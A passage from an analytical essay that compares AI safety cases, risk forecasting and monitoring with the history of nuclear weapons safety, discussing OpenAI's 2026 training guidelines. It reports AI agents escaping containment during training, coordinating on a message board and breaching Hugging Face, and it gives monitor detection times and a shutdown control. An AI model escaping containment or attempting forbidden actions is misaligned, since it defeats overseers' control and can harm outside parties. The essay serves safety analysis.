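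This resembles measuring the temperature at which a weak link fails, because the researchers learn how close the system is to failure without waiting for it to fail. It is much better evidence than a count of tests without failures. But they tested forecasts over at most a thousandfold increase in the number of questions, and they assumed that later questions would be similar in kind to earlier ones. They suggested that the method could extend to billions of questions, though checking that directly would be too expensive.

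Assuming that conditions stay the same is as risky here as it was for the switches at Goldsboro. A forecast based on ordinary questions may fail when people adapt their attacks to a model's refusals, or when users give the model new tools. The forecast also treats each question separately, but the Hugging Face attack arose from communication among many agents.

### Safety cases before training

A developer could also argue from the design and tests of a particular system, without relying on a track record. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applied the idea to developing AI systems as well as deploying them. Stevens wanted a similar kind of argument for nuclear weapons in the late 1960s.

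*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts arguments that an AI system is safe into four categories. The first is that the system is totally unable to cause a catastrophe. A nuclear bomb without its core was safe in this way. Once a system can cause serious harm, its developer needs another argument, such as that strong controls will prevent the harm.

OpenAI proposed in September 2026 that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any advanced reinforcement learning run. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star". The guidelines cover how developers train a model to behave well, contain it and monitor it. As The Indian Express noted, they apply only to this stage of training, not to later use.

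Some of the proposed procedures would have helped Sandia's engineers in the 1970s. According to 卜's Chinese article on the guidelines, *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, someone outside the group responsible for the safety case must write a dissenting report on any weaknesses, with an independent estimate of the risk. The training team must answer it. Each senior leader who reviews the case can veto the run, and a run stops automatically if nobody responds to a priority alert in time.

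When Fowler presented his concerns, the weapons stayed on alert unless somebody with authority decided to remove them. OpenAI's guidelines, by contrast, require the team that wants to continue to make its case first. That is the right default when nobody can estimate the danger well, but the people with the vetoes work for a company that benefits from finishing the run.

The guidelines also leave room for disagreement about what counts as safe enough. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risks from a model that reaches a critical level of capability during development. Carl Walske's nuclear standard set a precise limit of one in a million, but nobody could verify it from accidents. OpenAI's wording avoids that false precision, but it gives outside critics a less definite standard to hold the company to.

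Thezvi welcomed the guidelines but doubted that following all of them would make a sufficiently advanced system safe. He was wary of lists of specific risks, since a list may omit the one that matters. He also wanted OpenAI to count a model's attempt to do something forbidden as an incident, even if a safeguard stopped it or the model gave up. The nuclear record supports him on this, since the Defense Department's definition of an accident excluded the case of the four armed Mark 28 bombs.

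By November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases and was holding back models that needed more work. The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra suggests that OpenAI's reviews can lead to a costly decision, although Altman called the cancellation part of the normal course of business.

### How optimists can reply

Optimists can point out that AI developers can replay a failure to test new safeguards, which nuclear engineers could not do. Nobody could repeat the Goldsboro crash with a different switch, but OpenAI ran the recorded activity from the Hugging Face incident through its improved monitoring system. BusinessToday's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reported that, in the replay, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. OpenAI had earlier tested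 its new safeguards on a small set of long sessions in which a model had misbehaved. It found that they caught considerably more of the bad actions, and it judged the ones they missed to be minor.

Replays favour the new safeguards somewhat, because engineers designed them with knowledge of past failures. The escape in September was a fairer test, since the model used a gap that the company hadn't closed. The monitoring system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. Monitoring worked when containment failed, as layers of protection are supposed to. But this was a single success, and a monitor that missed half of all escapes would have had an even chance of catching this one.

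A second reply is that developers can intervene. Once the bombs had left the aircraft over North Carolina, nobody could do anything about them. IT之家 reported that OpenAI has built a control that can stop its research models' output within 35 seconds of an order. This gives AI developers a barrier that the falling bombs lacked, provided that the model is still running on the company's own computers and someone notices the problem in time. In July the agents used their message board for about five days.
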